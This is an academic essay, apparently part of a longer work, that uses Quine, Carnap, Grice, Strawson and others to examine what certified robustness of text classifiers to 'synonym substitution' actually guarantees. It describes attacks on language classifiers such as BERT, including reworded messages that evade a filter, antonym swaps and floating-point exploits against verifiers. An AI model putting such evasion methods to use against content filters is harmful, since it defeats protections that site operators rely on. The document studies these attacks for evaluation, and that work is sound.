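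One remedy is for the verifier to round the low end of every range down and the high end up. In the example, it would then calculate a range of 0 to 2 and refuse the certificate. Another is for the verifier to write out its proof for a simpler program to check, as Omri Isac and colleagues proposed in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Users then have to trust only the checker, so the regress is shorter but does not end.

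Neither remedy guarantees that the verifier has analysed the calculation the deployed machine performs. If the verifier subtracts the two large numbers before it adds the word's score, it gets a range of 1 to 2. This is correct for exact arithmetic, but wrong for a computer that does the addition first. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Even the most cautious of the three wordings should therefore specify the number format, software and hardware as well as the perturbation set.

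## Quine's objection that stipulation depends on prior synonymy

Two builders who disagree about perturbation sets need a standard from outside both sets. Synonymy is the obvious candidate, and builders often appeal to it when they describe their lists. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that philosophers who try to explain synonymy or analyticity by laying down rules rely on the notion they set out to explain. His argument also applies to anyone who lists word pairs and calls them synonyms.

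### Definitions that create synonymy and definitions that rely on it

Some philosophers hoped to explain why "no bachelor is married" is analytic by appealing to the definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man". Quine asked who had defined it that way, and when. A dictionary can't settle the matter, because a lexicographer is an empirical scientist who records how people already use words. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" does so because he believes the two were already synonyms.

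Quine accepted that one kind of definition creates synonymy. When somebody introduces a new sign purely as an abbreviation, it means the same as the longer expression because it was invented to do so. He called this "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". Suppose a builder's program replaces "the film under review" with the made-up word "tfur" before the classifier reads the text. Nobody can object that "tfur" has a slightly different tone, because the word had no earlier use.

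Explication depends partly on existing usage. The explicator wants to improve on the old word, so the new concept doesn't have to match it everywhere. But any word worth explicating already works well in some contexts, which Quine called "favored contexts", and the explicator has to preserve its use there while sharpening its use elsewhere. In 1951 Quine took this to mean that each favored context, as a whole, must be synonymous with the same context after the new expression replaces the old one. In Carnap's zoological example, "a trout is a fish" would have to mean the same as "a trout is a Piscis", whereas "a whale is a fish" could change from true to false. Two explicata may agree in the favored contexts and differ elsewhere, and choosing one of them creates a new synonymy by stipulation. In Quine's view, though, the explication still owes its success to synonymies that already existed.

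A perturbation set for film reviews can't consist of pure abbreviations, because reviewers were already using the words in it. Its builder relies on lexicographers' reports when copying word pairs from WordNet, or on statistics about how people write when computing them from word vectors. If the builder offers the set as an explication of "harmless rewording", the favored contexts are the cases that nearly everyone would judge alike, such as that replacing "film" with "movie" in "a dull film" is harmless and replacing "dull" with "gripping" is not.

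Quine's argument therefore defeats the claim that an explication of "harmless rewording" is independent of what people already mean. It doesn't affect the proof, which would work equally well if the list paired nonsense words.

### A class without a reason for its name

Carnap had hoped that explicit rules would make the analytic sentences of a constructed language clear, even if those of English were not. Quine imagined a constructed language L0 with a rule that lists its analytic sentences. A reader of the rule learns which sentences are called analytic, but not what "analytic" means. We could let the list define "analytic for L0" as a new expression, but Quine thought it would then be less misleading to call the class K. A logician can specify any number of classes K, M and N without explaining what it means to say that K, rather than M or N, is the class of analytic sentences.

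Three rules for a perturbation set show the same problem:

- **K** lets each word's eight nearest neighbours replace it.
- **M** lets any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 replace it.
- **N** lets any word with the same first letter replace it.

Rule N allows "a terrible film" to become "a terrific film", but it is as exact as the other two. A classifier that looked only at the first letter of each word would have a certificate for every review under N. If its builder claimed it was robust to synonym substitution, readers would rightly object that N doesn't list synonyms. That objection relies on a concept of synonymy that none of the three rules explains.

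In one of the repairs to Carnap's approach that Quine considered, a rule avoids the word "analytic" and just stipulates that certain sentences are true. A sentence would then be analytic if it is true according to such a "semantical rule". But not every list of truths counts as a set of semantical rules, and Quine could see nothing to distinguish those that do except that they appear under the heading "Semantical Rules".

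One might also define a constructed language as a language in the ordinary sense paired with its semantical rules. Quine answered that one could equally pair the language with a list of its analytic sentences, which would explain nothing. Similarly, a builder who supplies the classifier and the list together tells customers which list the certificate uses, but does not show that the list contains synonyms.

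Carnap conceded part of this a year later, admitting that any definition of "meaning postulate" would have to be a separate list for each system. Quine had called such a list K.

Quine's question also poses a problem for comparing the certified accuracies reported by Jia and colleagues with those reported by Ye and colleagues. Both measure the same property, "robustness to synonyms", only if some concept of synonymy covers both papers' rules, and neither rule supplies one.

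### Postulates and acts of inquiry

In the 1961 text of the essay, Quine compares semantical rules with postulates. Relative to a given set of postulates, a postulate is simply a member of the set. But someone who has only a notation, however well they understand it, can't say which of its true statements are the postulates. Quine says this is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since any point can be one if somebody sets out from there. Statements are postulates only relative to an act of inquiry, in which people are interested, "for the year or the argument", in what they can derive from those statements.

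In 1975, for example, the speed of light was a measured value, 299,792,458 metres per second, with an uncertainty of about one metre per second. In 1983 an international conference redefined the metre so that the figure became exact. A sentence that had reported a measurement now followed from a definition, though physicists went on using it in much the same calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later essay in which Quine accepts that such "legislative acts" happen repeatedly. He denied that anyone had made clear what it means to divide the resulting truths into those true by meaning and those true by nature.

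Carnap would have said that physicists adopted a new language in 1983, because one of their rules had changed. *Reconsidering Carnap vs Quine on Individuating Languages* (Willems, 2024) traces much of the dispute to a disagreement over whether such a change creates a new language. Quine held that people can revise any sentence and still speak the same language, whereas Carnap held that a sentence that was analytic under the old rules remains analytic in the old language, even after everyone has stopped using that language. Willems thinks both accounts can describe every actual revision, and prefers Carnap's because it gives a more useful way of telling languages apart.

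Both accounts imply that the builder should put a date or version number on the list. Suppose the builder issues certificates in May and removes "toughest" as a substitute for "worst" in June. The May certificates are still true of the May list. They also cover the June list, as long as the classifier hasn't changed, because a verdict that is constant on a set is constant on every subset. If the builder instead adds a word in June, the affected reviews need new proofs.

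In this passage, Quine called the notion of a semantical rule as sensible as that of a postulate, provided people understand it as relative to some enterprise, such as teaching newcomers when the sentences of a language are true. On this view, the builder can issue a cautious certificate, since it concerns only one classifier and one dated list, but can't claim that publishing the list has made its pairs synonyms in English.

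### The relocation objection in full

Quine's arguments let us state the relocation objection more exactly. A rule for *B* defines a class of texts. Suppose the builder calls the members of *B*(*x*) synonymous variants of the review *x*. If "synonymous variant" is only a new name for "member of *B*(*x*)", the name adds nothing to the rule and gives no reason to prefer that rule to another. If the words have their ordinary sense, the builder has claimed that the variants mean what the review means, and neither the rule nor the proof supports that claim. The builder stipulated an equivalence to avoid deciding which texts mean the same, but now has to decide that when choosing the rule.

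Quine's objection is strong against a language builder who uses the word "synonymous" to justify a list of meaning postulates, but weaker against one who justifies the list another way. His argument about K, M and N shows that a rule can't explain why its author chose it, but it doesn't show that only synonymy could explain the choice.

### Carnap's reply and the three senses of "analytic"

Carnap replied in 1955, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length. He took Quine to be asking whether ordinary usage contains any clear concept that corresponds to the formal one, and to think that without such a counterpart the formal concept would be "arbitrary and without purpose". Carnap thought that a formal concept without a counterpart could still prove fruitful through its use in developing new languages, although this would be a slow process. There may be a simpler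 answer to the objection if a vague counterpart exists and someone can describe a procedure for applying it. Carnap proposed such a procedure, which involves questioning speakers.

The same article distinguishes three things that a theory of analyticity might cover:

- **Natural languages.** Quine's criticism has some force here, at least at first sight, and philosophers are still debating it.
- **All constructed languages at once.** Quine was right that Carnap had no general definition of "analytic" for these. Carnap had suggested in 1934 and 1942 that one might be possible, but by 1950 he realised that this had been rash.
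- **One specified constructed language.** Carnap gave exact definitions for nearly every language he built, and the article holds that Quine's criticism doesn't affect them.

According to Willems, Carnap called the demand for a general definition "manifestly unreasonable", because two languages may have no analytic sentences in common. The Encyclopedia compares Carnap's position with that of the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined truth for a particular formal language but not for all languages. Logicians have nevertheless applied Tarski's methods to many other languages.

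For a certificate, the corresponding questions are whether "cheap" and "inexpensive" are synonyms in English, what would make a rule for any given task a rule of synonymy, and whether a given text belongs to *B*(*x*). The certificate depends only on the last question, which the published rule settles.

A follower of Quine could accept all this and still ask what Carnap gained by writing "analytic" instead of "K". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer. In each of Carnap's languages, "analytic" picks out the sentences that come with the language and have no empirical content of their own, so it describes a role that different classes of sentences can fill. "Perturbation set" likewise describes the role that a class of texts has in a proof, and a reader can understand that role without believing that the texts are synonymous.

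The builder will find it harder to use Carnap's appeal to fruitfulness. Logicians can judge a logical concept by what it lets them prove, but people buy a certified classifier because of how ordinary reviewers write. A perturbation set that matched nobody's idea of harmless rewording might still be fruitful if classifiers certified on it resisted real attacks better than others did, but the builder would need evidence of that. The test in which an attack reduced SAFER's accuracy to 9.5% is evidence against the idea that certificates on a synonym list give such protection.

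Howard Stein recalled that after Quine gave a talk in Chicago in 1951, Carnap said that he and Quine disagreed about which course would be most fruitful for science. Carnap expected large gains from formal languages, and Quine did not. Carnap wanted people to pursue both programmes, and thought that he and Quine could agree on which had succeeded if they lived another two hundred years.

### Grice and Strawson on stipulated synonymy

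Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) argues against Quine from his own remark about abbreviation. They imagined a man who says he understands the idea of one thing fitting into another only in cases where it was made to fit. They argued that his position is incoherent, and that Quine's is too if he finds synonymy transparent when a convention creates it and unintelligible otherwise. If Quine didn't mean the remark seriously, they said, he should explain what relation an abbreviation creates between two expressions and why the same relation couldn't exist without a convention. They concluded that stipulated synonymy makes sense only because synonymy by usage does, just as law requires custom.

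The comparison with fitting is persuasive if synonymy is like a key's fit in a lock, which we can test without knowing who made the key. But some relations exist only because of a decision. A government can make a banknote legal tender, and it doesn't follow that other paper could be legal tender without such a decision. Quine could say that an abbreviation only permits us to write one expression in place of another. A published list of swaps also permits this.

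Grice and Strawson might answer that people used shells as money before governments issued notes, and that speakers use "film" and "movie" interchangeably without anyone's permission. This answer is plausible, but it makes the existence of synonymy depend on how consistently speakers behave.

Grice and Strawson had other arguments that don't rely on abbreviation. Quine had rejected explanations of "analytic" that used "synonymous", "necessary" or "self-contradictory", because these terms needed explaining too. Grice and Strawson took him to be demanding a strict definition that avoids the whole family of terms, and doubted that many expressions could meet that demand. "Morally wrong" probably can't, but few people think it is meaningless.

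Grice and Strawson offered an informal explanation instead. Suppose one person claims that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, and another claims that the child is an adult. We wouldn't believe the first person, but we would have to give in if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. If the second person insisted that the claim was literal, we would say we didn't understand it. Grice and Strawson thought this difference between disbelief and failure to understand could help explain logical impossibility, which belongs to the same family of concepts as analyticity. They also observed that people who use "analytic" largely agree about new cases as well as those they were taught, which suggests that the word marks a real distinction.

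If Grice and Strawson are right, the claim "this classifier is robust to synonym substitution" can be true or false, which a radical follower of Quine would deny. But their being right doesn't make the claim true, and the builder would still have to show that the list contains every synonym.

Grice and Strawson's argument doesn't settle the hard cases either. Quine wrote that he didn't know whether "everything green is extended" is analytic, and blamed his uncertainty on the word "analytic". Grice and Strawson replied that we hesitate just as much over whether the sentence is true, because we haven't decided whether a point of green light counts as extended. Usage doesn't settle whether a word applies in every case. The same is probably true of "cheap" and "inexpensive", so a better theory of synonymy might not help us decide whether they are synonymous.

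### Explication without a claim of synonymy

Quine later gave a different account of explication in his book *Word and Object* (1960). His main example is the ordered pair, which mathematicians write as (*x*, *y*) and use to treat two things, in a fixed order, as a single object. The relation of fatherhood, for instance, becomes a class of pairs such as (Abraham, Isaac). According to Gustafsson (2006), in *Quine on Explication and Elimination*, many philosophers found such pairs unclear and wanted to know what an ordered pair really is. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce answered that it is a kind of mental diagram. But mathematicians require only one thing of ordered pairs:

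if (*x*, *y*) = (*z*, *w*), then *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*.

Norbert Wiener and Kazimierz Kuratowski each found sets that meet this requirement. Kuratowski's version of the pair is {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. Pairs of whole numbers can also be defined as numbers. If (*x*, *y*) is 2^*x* × 3^*y*, then (1, 2) is 2 × 9 = 18, and we can recover the 1 and the 2 because 18 has only one prime factorisation. We could equally well use 3^*x* × 2^*y*, which makes 12 the pair (1, 2), whereas the first scheme makes it (2, 1). Both schemes meet the requirement, and Quine counted all such versions as right. He called the points on which they differ "don't-cares".

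In *Quine on Explication*, Raab (2021) calls such a requirement a purpose postulate. On this account, we explicate a troublesome expression by identifying what makes it worth keeping and finding a clear substitute that serves the same purpose. We don't claim that the two are synonymous. Quine summed this up as "explication is elimination", meaning that we no longer need the old expression in any sense that caused trouble.

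Quine treated numbers in the same way. Any infinite series can serve as the numbers if each member has only finitely many others before it, so the sets of Zermelo and von Neumann both qualify. Gottlob Frege had identified each number *n* with the class of all classes that have *n* members. Some critics objected that "has *n* members" does not mean "belongs to *n*". Quine answered that Frege had replaced the surrounding words as well as the number. A builder can likewise replace the whole sentence "the verdict is robust to synonym substitution" with "the verdict is the same on every text that the rule generates", and then doesn't need a definition of "synonym".

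This account largely removes Quine's earlier demand. It requires only a formula that set theory can prove, so no sentence about ordered pairs has to mean the same as a sentence about sets. Quine also argues in *Word and Object* that translation is indeterminate, so he had good reason to stop basing explication on synonymy. He credited Carnap with the same view of explication, citing *Meaning and Necessity*, first published in 1947. In a passage that Raab quotes, Carnap wrote that an explicatum must be usable in place of the explicandum but doesn't have to be as close as possible to it in meaning. So in 1951 Quine was probably asking more of explication than Carnap had.

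The builder still has to state the purpose, and Quine noted that the ordered pair was unusual in having such a short and explicit requirement. For "harmless rewording", a builder could require the set to contain most of the swaps from last year's attacks. But a builder who requires every variant to mean the same as the original review has put synonymy back into the purpose. The relocation objection succeeds only against the second builder.

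Raab argues that Quine's account applies only to nouns that seem to name objects, and only when the new theory already contains objects that can serve as replacements. Several of Quine's own examples, such as "if" sentences, don't meet these conditions. "The harmless rewordings of *x*" does, since it is a noun phrase and the builder's theory already contains sets of texts.

A more awkward condition, for Quine, is that the person who used the original expression normally decides whether the substitute is good enough, because only that person can judge whether it serves their purposes. He thought we can't translate an opponent's sentences into our own notation and then hold the opponent to the consequences. Builders can therefore choose a replacement for their own talk of harmless rewording. But if a customer asks for a classifier that harmless rewording won't mislead, the purpose is the customer's,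 so the builder has to show the customer the list, or a fair sample of it, and ask whether it will do.

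## Strawson's objection that an exact concept changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in *Carnap's Views on Constructed Systems versus Natural Languages in Analytic Philosophy* (1963) that explication replaces an inexact concept with an exact one and so may leave the original question unanswered. For example, a customer who asks for a classifier that harmless rewording won't mislead may never have heard of perturbation sets, and may still want the original question answered after the builder offers an exact concept. Carnap replied to Strawson in the same volume.

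### What a puzzled person wants to know

Strawson accepted that scientists may replace an everyday concept with an exact one for scientific purposes, but he objected to offering the replacement to somebody who is puzzled about the everyday concept. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. The textbook may be correct, but the man was presumably asking about feelings. Strawson wrote that to offer exact scientific concepts in answer to a typical philosophical problem is "to change the subject".

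Strawson's reason was that the concepts we use depend on our purposes. People use language to plead in court, to judge one another's characters and to describe how things look and feel. A concept designed for science has a narrower purpose, so it can't replace ordinary concepts in all these uses.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the argument using a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor anything of the kind. Each step looks sound, but the conclusion is hard to believe. Strawson thought that a philosopher faced with such a paradox has to find the mistake and explain why it didn't look like one.

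Suppose the philosopher replaces "warm" and "cold" with temperature. The argument then fails, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on anyone's sensations, and Jessica or Luke may have misjudged the temperature. But this doesn't show that either of them was wrong about whether the plate is warm, or explain why neither seemed to be. The paradox disappears only because nobody can state it in the new vocabulary. Carnap's visitor to the heated room trusts the thermometer over his sensations, but someone puzzled about the plate wants to know whether the visitor should.

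Strawson objected less to substitutes that stay close to the ordinary concept. He thought they could help, but only if the philosopher explains exactly how they resemble the ordinary concept and how they differ from it. That requires describing how the ordinary concept works, and the description might solve the problem by itself.

### Carnap's pocketknife

Carnap complained that Strawson had assumed a sharp boundary between everyday and scientific concepts, when there is only a continuum. "Temperature" and "4:30 p.m." are exact expressions that have passed into everyday speech. Carnap even allowed that an explicatum might belong to a more exact part of natural language (Justus 2012, *Carnap on concept determination*).

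Carnap also thought that people with philosophical problems "often deceive themselves" in believing that they know how to use the words involved. He thought Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nothing can move, came from misinterpreting ordinary expressions for motion. If ordinary words cause such problems, more exact ones should help solve them. He compared natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

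Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, answer that Strawson needs no sharp boundary, since almost everybody uses concepts such as knowledge, truth and justice. They also observe that a philosopher, not ordinary speakers, misinterpreted the words for motion. A person can use a word well without being able to explain what it means. If the word causes trouble only in a philosopher's argument, there may be nothing wrong with it.

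Maher (2007) defends Carnap in *Explication Defended* but thinks this reply is inadequate. Nobody criticises the bacteriologist for using a microtome, because his problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson had in mind somebody who wants to know how to use the pocketknife, and he can't learn that from a microtome. Suppose we want to know whether some evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, in the ordinary sense of "probable". Carnap could define an exact function and calculate its value, but he hadn't explained what we could learn from the result about the ordinary question.

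Justus defends explication differently, arguing that philosophers may want to improve their concepts for use in inquiry rather than describe the ones people already have. Explication is a good method for improving concepts, and he thinks its record in science shows this. Strawson could agree, because he was objecting on behalf of people who want to describe existing concepts.

### Going back to the ordinary question

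Maher proposes a better reply. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary sentence *S* is true. We replace its inexact concepts with exact ones to get a sentence *S′*, and find out whether *S′* is true. This doesn't settle *S*, but it can help in three ways:

1. Trying to write *S′* often shows that *S* was ambiguous or incomplete.
2. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, they will probably match here too, which is a reason to think that *S* and *S′* are both true or both false.
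3. We can translate the proof or disproof of *S′* back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound.

Maher applied this to Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes "all F are G" more probable. Writing the claim exactly showed that Nicod had failed to mention background evidence. Maher proved that the exact version is false when there is no such evidence, and then gave an informal counterpart of the proof. "All unicorns are white" is almost certainly true, because there are almost certainly no unicorns and standard logic counts the sentence as true if there are none. Discovering a white unicorn would make a brown one less incredible, and so make the generalisation less probable.

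Schroeder and Preston rightly point out that this example depends on what we already know about unicorns, though it was supposed to involve no background evidence. They also pose a dilemma for the whole method. If the exact concept differs from the ordinary one in a way that affects the argument, a proof of *S′* won't help with *S*. If it doesn't, we could have argued for *S* directly. But this seems to overlook that an exact concept can make an argument much easier to find, even if anyone can follow the argument afterwards without it.

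Pinder thinks such replies don't answer Strawson's main criticism, because they address the claim that explication is always irrelevant to philosophy, which is cruder than the claim Strawson made. Pinder distinguishes partial explication, in which theorists introduce a new concept but keep using the old one, from full explication, in which the new concept replaces the old one in the relevant theoretical work. On his reading, Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only to full explication, and only when the new concept was designed to be fruitful for science. Maher has to keep *S* to compare it with *S′*, so his explication is partial and Strawson's charge doesn't apply to it.

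Pinder replies in a similar way to the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who used experiments to show that an exact concept can match an ordinary one. Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the draws. On average, their judgements were closer to his formula for explanatory power than to rival formulas. But Strawson never denied that somebody could establish such a match. Schupbach's results could count as part of the description of the ordinary concept, which according to Strawson provides most of the clarification.

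Pinder thinks Strawson underrated how much exact concepts can help, since Maher's method can't work without one. Full explication doesn't always change the subject either. In 2006 astronomers replaced the everyday concept of a planet with a defined one that excludes Pluto. This didn't change the subject, because they wanted a principled way to classify bodies in the solar system and nobody had asked them to explain what was puzzling about the old word.

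### How this differs from Quine's objection

Quine doubted that anyone had made the concept of synonymy clear. Strawson disagreed, and had defended the concept in his 1956 paper with Grice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he counted meaning among the core concepts that people must use and need not justify by reducing them to something more basic. So for Strawson the ordinary question makes sense, and anyone who asks it is entitled to an answer.

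A builder can avoid Quine's objection by claiming only that the verdict is the same on every text the rule generates, but can then face Strawson's. Strawson could accept that this claim is clear and true, yet object that it doesn't answer the customer's question, which was about rewording.

### Two buyers of a text filter

An invented case about filter certificates, which none of these philosophers discusses, shows when the objection succeeds. Anna and Ben run noticeboard websites that ban ticket resale, and both are considering buying the same filter. It has a certificate for the banned message "Selling two tickets for tonight, cash only". The published list of substitutions allows "offering" or "flogging" for "selling", "seats", "passes" or "tix" for "tickets", and "2nite" for "tonight". This gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 versions, counting the original, and the filter provably blocks all of them.

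A spam program keeps posting this message to Anna, varying the words according to a fixed table. She has a copy of the table, and every swap in it is on the filter's list. She wants to know whether the filter will block every version of this message the program can produce, and the certificate shows that it will. She doesn't care whether "flogging" means the same as "selling", because the program will make that swap either way. If she had first asked for protection against "rewording", she could drop the word without losing anything.

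Ben wants to be sure that nobody can get the message past the filter by rewording it. A seller writes, "Two of us can't make the show tonight. Bring cash and our places are yours." Ben's readers would recognise the same offer, but this message isn't one of the 24 versions the certificate covers, so the certificate would still be true if the filter let it through. If the builder tells Ben that "reworded" means "altered by the listed swaps", the builder has answered a different question, like someone in Strawson's example who offers a physiology textbook to a person who wishes he understood the human heart.

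Ben's question is vague in places. He may not know whether a hint that only regular buyers understand would count as a rewording. But the seller's message clearly is a rewording, and one clear rewording that gets through is enough to show that the assurance Ben wanted would have been false. He can see this without a general criterion of synonymy. So Strawson seems right that an inexact question can be a perfectly good one.

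Maher's method helps Ben somewhat. Let *S* be "nobody can reword this message and get it past the filter", and let *S′* be "none of the 24 versions gets past the filter". To get from *S* to *S′*, the builder has to ask Ben whether translations or messages split across two posts count as rewordings, which Ben may not have considered.

But the truth of *S′* is only weak evidence for *S*. Maher's second step relies on the fact that the exact concept matched the ordinary one in other cases, but sellers who find the listed words blocked will look for cases where the two differ. Translating the proof doesn't work either. A proof by interval bounds, for example, needs a list of the allowed words, and nobody has a list of everything a seller might write.

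If "Selling two tix for tonight, cash only" had got past the filter, *S* would have been false as well as *S′*, because that message is an obvious rewording. So checking the list can show Ben that a filter is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

The builder can still sell Ben the filter honestly by giving him the certificate and telling him plainly what the list leaves out. In Pinder's terms, this is a partial explication, because Ben's own question remains unanswered. Knowing what the list leaves out is probably more useful to Ben than the proof, as Strawson would have expected.

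### When replacement is legitimate

Maher points out that Carnap and Strawson agreed that an exact concept replaces an ordinary one only for certain purposes. The two buyers suggest a test for identifying those purposes. A builder may replace "harmless rewording" with a perturbation set if the user can, without using the old concept, both state their purpose and check whether the replacement serves it. Anna can do both, since she wants to block what the program makes out of one message and can compare its table with the published list. Ben can't even state his purpose without talking about rewording or something very like it.

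This is close to Pinder's proposal that we should judge a new concept by the theoretical aims that led somebody to introduce it. The requirement about checking is added because people can restate a purpose too easily. Ben might decide that he really wants no more than five complaints a month about ticket sellers. He can say this without mentioning rewording, and he can count complaints. But the certificate doesn't tell him how many complaints to expect, so he would have to try the filter to find out. He should also ask whether he would mind a ticket offer that nobody complained about. If he would, he has changed his question to fit an answer that was easier to get.

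Anna could end up in the same position. If the program's author adds "spots" to the table as another word for "tickets", the certificate will still be true but will no longer cover everything the program can post. She can discover this by comparing the table with the list again, without deciding what any word means. But if she really wanted to keep ticket sellers off her site, and the program was only how they were getting in, then she had the same question as Ben from the start. The builder should ask her about this before selling her the filter.

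## Preserving the label instead of the meaning

Ben seemed unable to state his purpose without talking about rewording, but perhaps he could ask for a filter that blocks every message offering tickets for resale. It would then not matter whether "our places are yours" means the same as "selling two tickets", because both messages break the rule. More generally, one can argue that robustness never depended on synonymy. A classifier's job is to give the correct answer, so a change to a text is harmless if the correct answer stays the same.

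Jia and colleagues take this view when they aim for "label-preserving" changes, where a text's label is the category it correctly belongs to. Ye and colleagues use sets of the same form but aim to preserve meaning. They still count a verdict on a variant as correct only if it matches the original's label, so their variants must keep the label whether or not they keep the meaning.

### Two relations between texts

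Let *O*(*x*) be the correct label of text *x*. A change from *x* to *x′* is label-preserving if *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*), and meaning-preserving if *x′* says the same thing as *x*. Having the same label is an equivalence relation, unlike being a near neighbour, so it divides texts into as many classes as the task has labels. Film reviews form two very large classes, positive and negative, if we set aside texts that are neither.

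A change can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. "The plot was dull" and "the acting was poor" are both negative, but a viewer could agree with one and reject the other. In a less obvious case, the attack program that Jia and colleagues used changed "The creature looked very cheesy" to "The creature seemed supremely dorky", as part of a longer series of changes that misled an ordinary network. "Cheesy" and "dorky" don't mean quite the same thing, but both descriptions are negative.

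A change can also preserve the meaning without preserving the label. "The film commences at eight" and "the film kicks off at eight" give the same information, but a classifier that detects formality should label them differently. The point holds even if tone is part of meaning, because a classifier that separates British from American spelling should distinguish "a colourful film" from "a colorful film", which have the same tone.

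Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task, so a guarantee about label-preserving changes has to specify the task. Replacing "the plot was dull" with "the acting was poor" keeps the label if the task is to classify sentiment, but changes it if a cinema is sorting complaints by subject. If the label depends only on what a text says, as sentiment more or less does, every change that preserves meaning also preserves the label. Synonyms are then a safe choice for the perturbation set, though they leave out most of the changes that keep the label.

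### What it takes to know the label

Suppose *B*(*x*) contained every text with the same label as *x*. A certificate for one positive review would then cover every possible positive review. But a builder who had a rule for this set wouldn't need the classifier, because they could classify a new review by checking whether it belonged to the set for a known positive review.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result about distances. They call a distance aligned with the labels if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class is enough to solve the task perfectly, because the example nearest to a new input always shares its label. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can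 define an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two inputs get the same label and 1 when they don't. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the task.

This result rules out a perfect set but not a useful one. The builder only needs some set whose members all share a label, and can often know that two texts share a label without knowing which label it is. Replacing "film" with "movie" presumably doesn't affect the sentiment of a review, whatever that sentiment is. But the natural justification for this is that the words mean the same and sentiment depends on meaning, so the builder is relying on synonymy again, this time as evidence about labels.

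The builder could get independent evidence by paying people to label a random sample of variants. But these sets are so large that even a perfect result on the sample could still miss a huge number of exceptions. Testing a classifier by sampling has the same problem.

The formal definition that Jia and colleagues use stipulates that every variant has the label of the original, without exception. If readers would give a variant *x′* a different label from the original *x*, a certified classifier that is right about the original must be wrong about the variant. The certificate guarantees that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), and *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), so *f*(*x′*) differs from *O*(*x′*). Certified accuracy still counts the review as a success.

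The guarantee in *CluCERT* isn't limited to synonyms and sets no condition on the correct label. For the text "a good film", a certificate covering any one-word change would guarantee the wrong verdict on "a bad film". The risk is smaller for a long review, whose label seldom depends on one word. Constancy may still be worth measuring for its own sake. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model as invariable if it gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a question, whether or not the answer is correct.

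### Certified errors about digits

Researchers first studied this failure in image recognition, where they call it excessive invariance. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues described inputs that change in ways that matter to people without changing the model's output. Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues later looked for such inputs inside the sets that certificates cover.

They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program took an image of one digit and searched for an image of another digit that resembled it closely after a small rotation, shift or change of size. It then altered the first image to look more like the second, within a fixed limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered images.

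One version of the program could change each pixel by up to 40% of the range from black to white. For 37 of the 100 images it altered, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. When one of the researchers altered 50 images by hand within the same limit, 88% of them reached that level of agreement.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that another team had proved to be at least 87% accurate under changes of this size. On the program's 100 images, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels on only 63%. People had changed their minds about 37 images, so a classifier that ignored the changes would have done about as well. On the handmade images it agreed with people only 12% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it was a mistake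 to assume that every image in the set kept its label.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because the test images are as neat as the training images. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and changes of this size don't destroy the pattern. A classifier that relied on such features could be accurate and certifiable on the test set without having learned what an 8 looks like.

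A limit of 40% is nearly 13 times the typical 8/255, and a certificate for a much smaller set might not guarantee any errors. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes below 10% did worse on the researchers' altered images than a model without such training. Training a model to be insensitive to small changes seems to have made it insensitive to some larger ones too.

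### Synonyms, antonyms and obstinate classifiers

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect in text. They distinguish fickle errors, in which the model's verdict changes but the correct label doesn't, from obstinate errors, in which the correct label changes but the model's verdict doesn't. For example, BERT classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of another question about the difference between the two. When "sameness" replaced "difference", BERT still classified the questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

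Chen and colleagues used SAFER's random synonym replacements to train BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on inference between sentences, a task Jia and colleagues had also used, and on spotting duplicate questions. They then attacked the models by replacing words with synonyms and, separately, by replacing a single word with its opposite. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after ordinary training and after SAFER training.

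| Model and task | Synonym attacks: ordinary | Synonym attacks: SAFER | Antonym attacks: ordinary | Antonym attacks: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 36.6 | 10.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 30.9 | 10.0 | 55.9 | 67.2 |
| BERT, duplicate questions | 21.2 | 4.8 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 18.9 | 4.9 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

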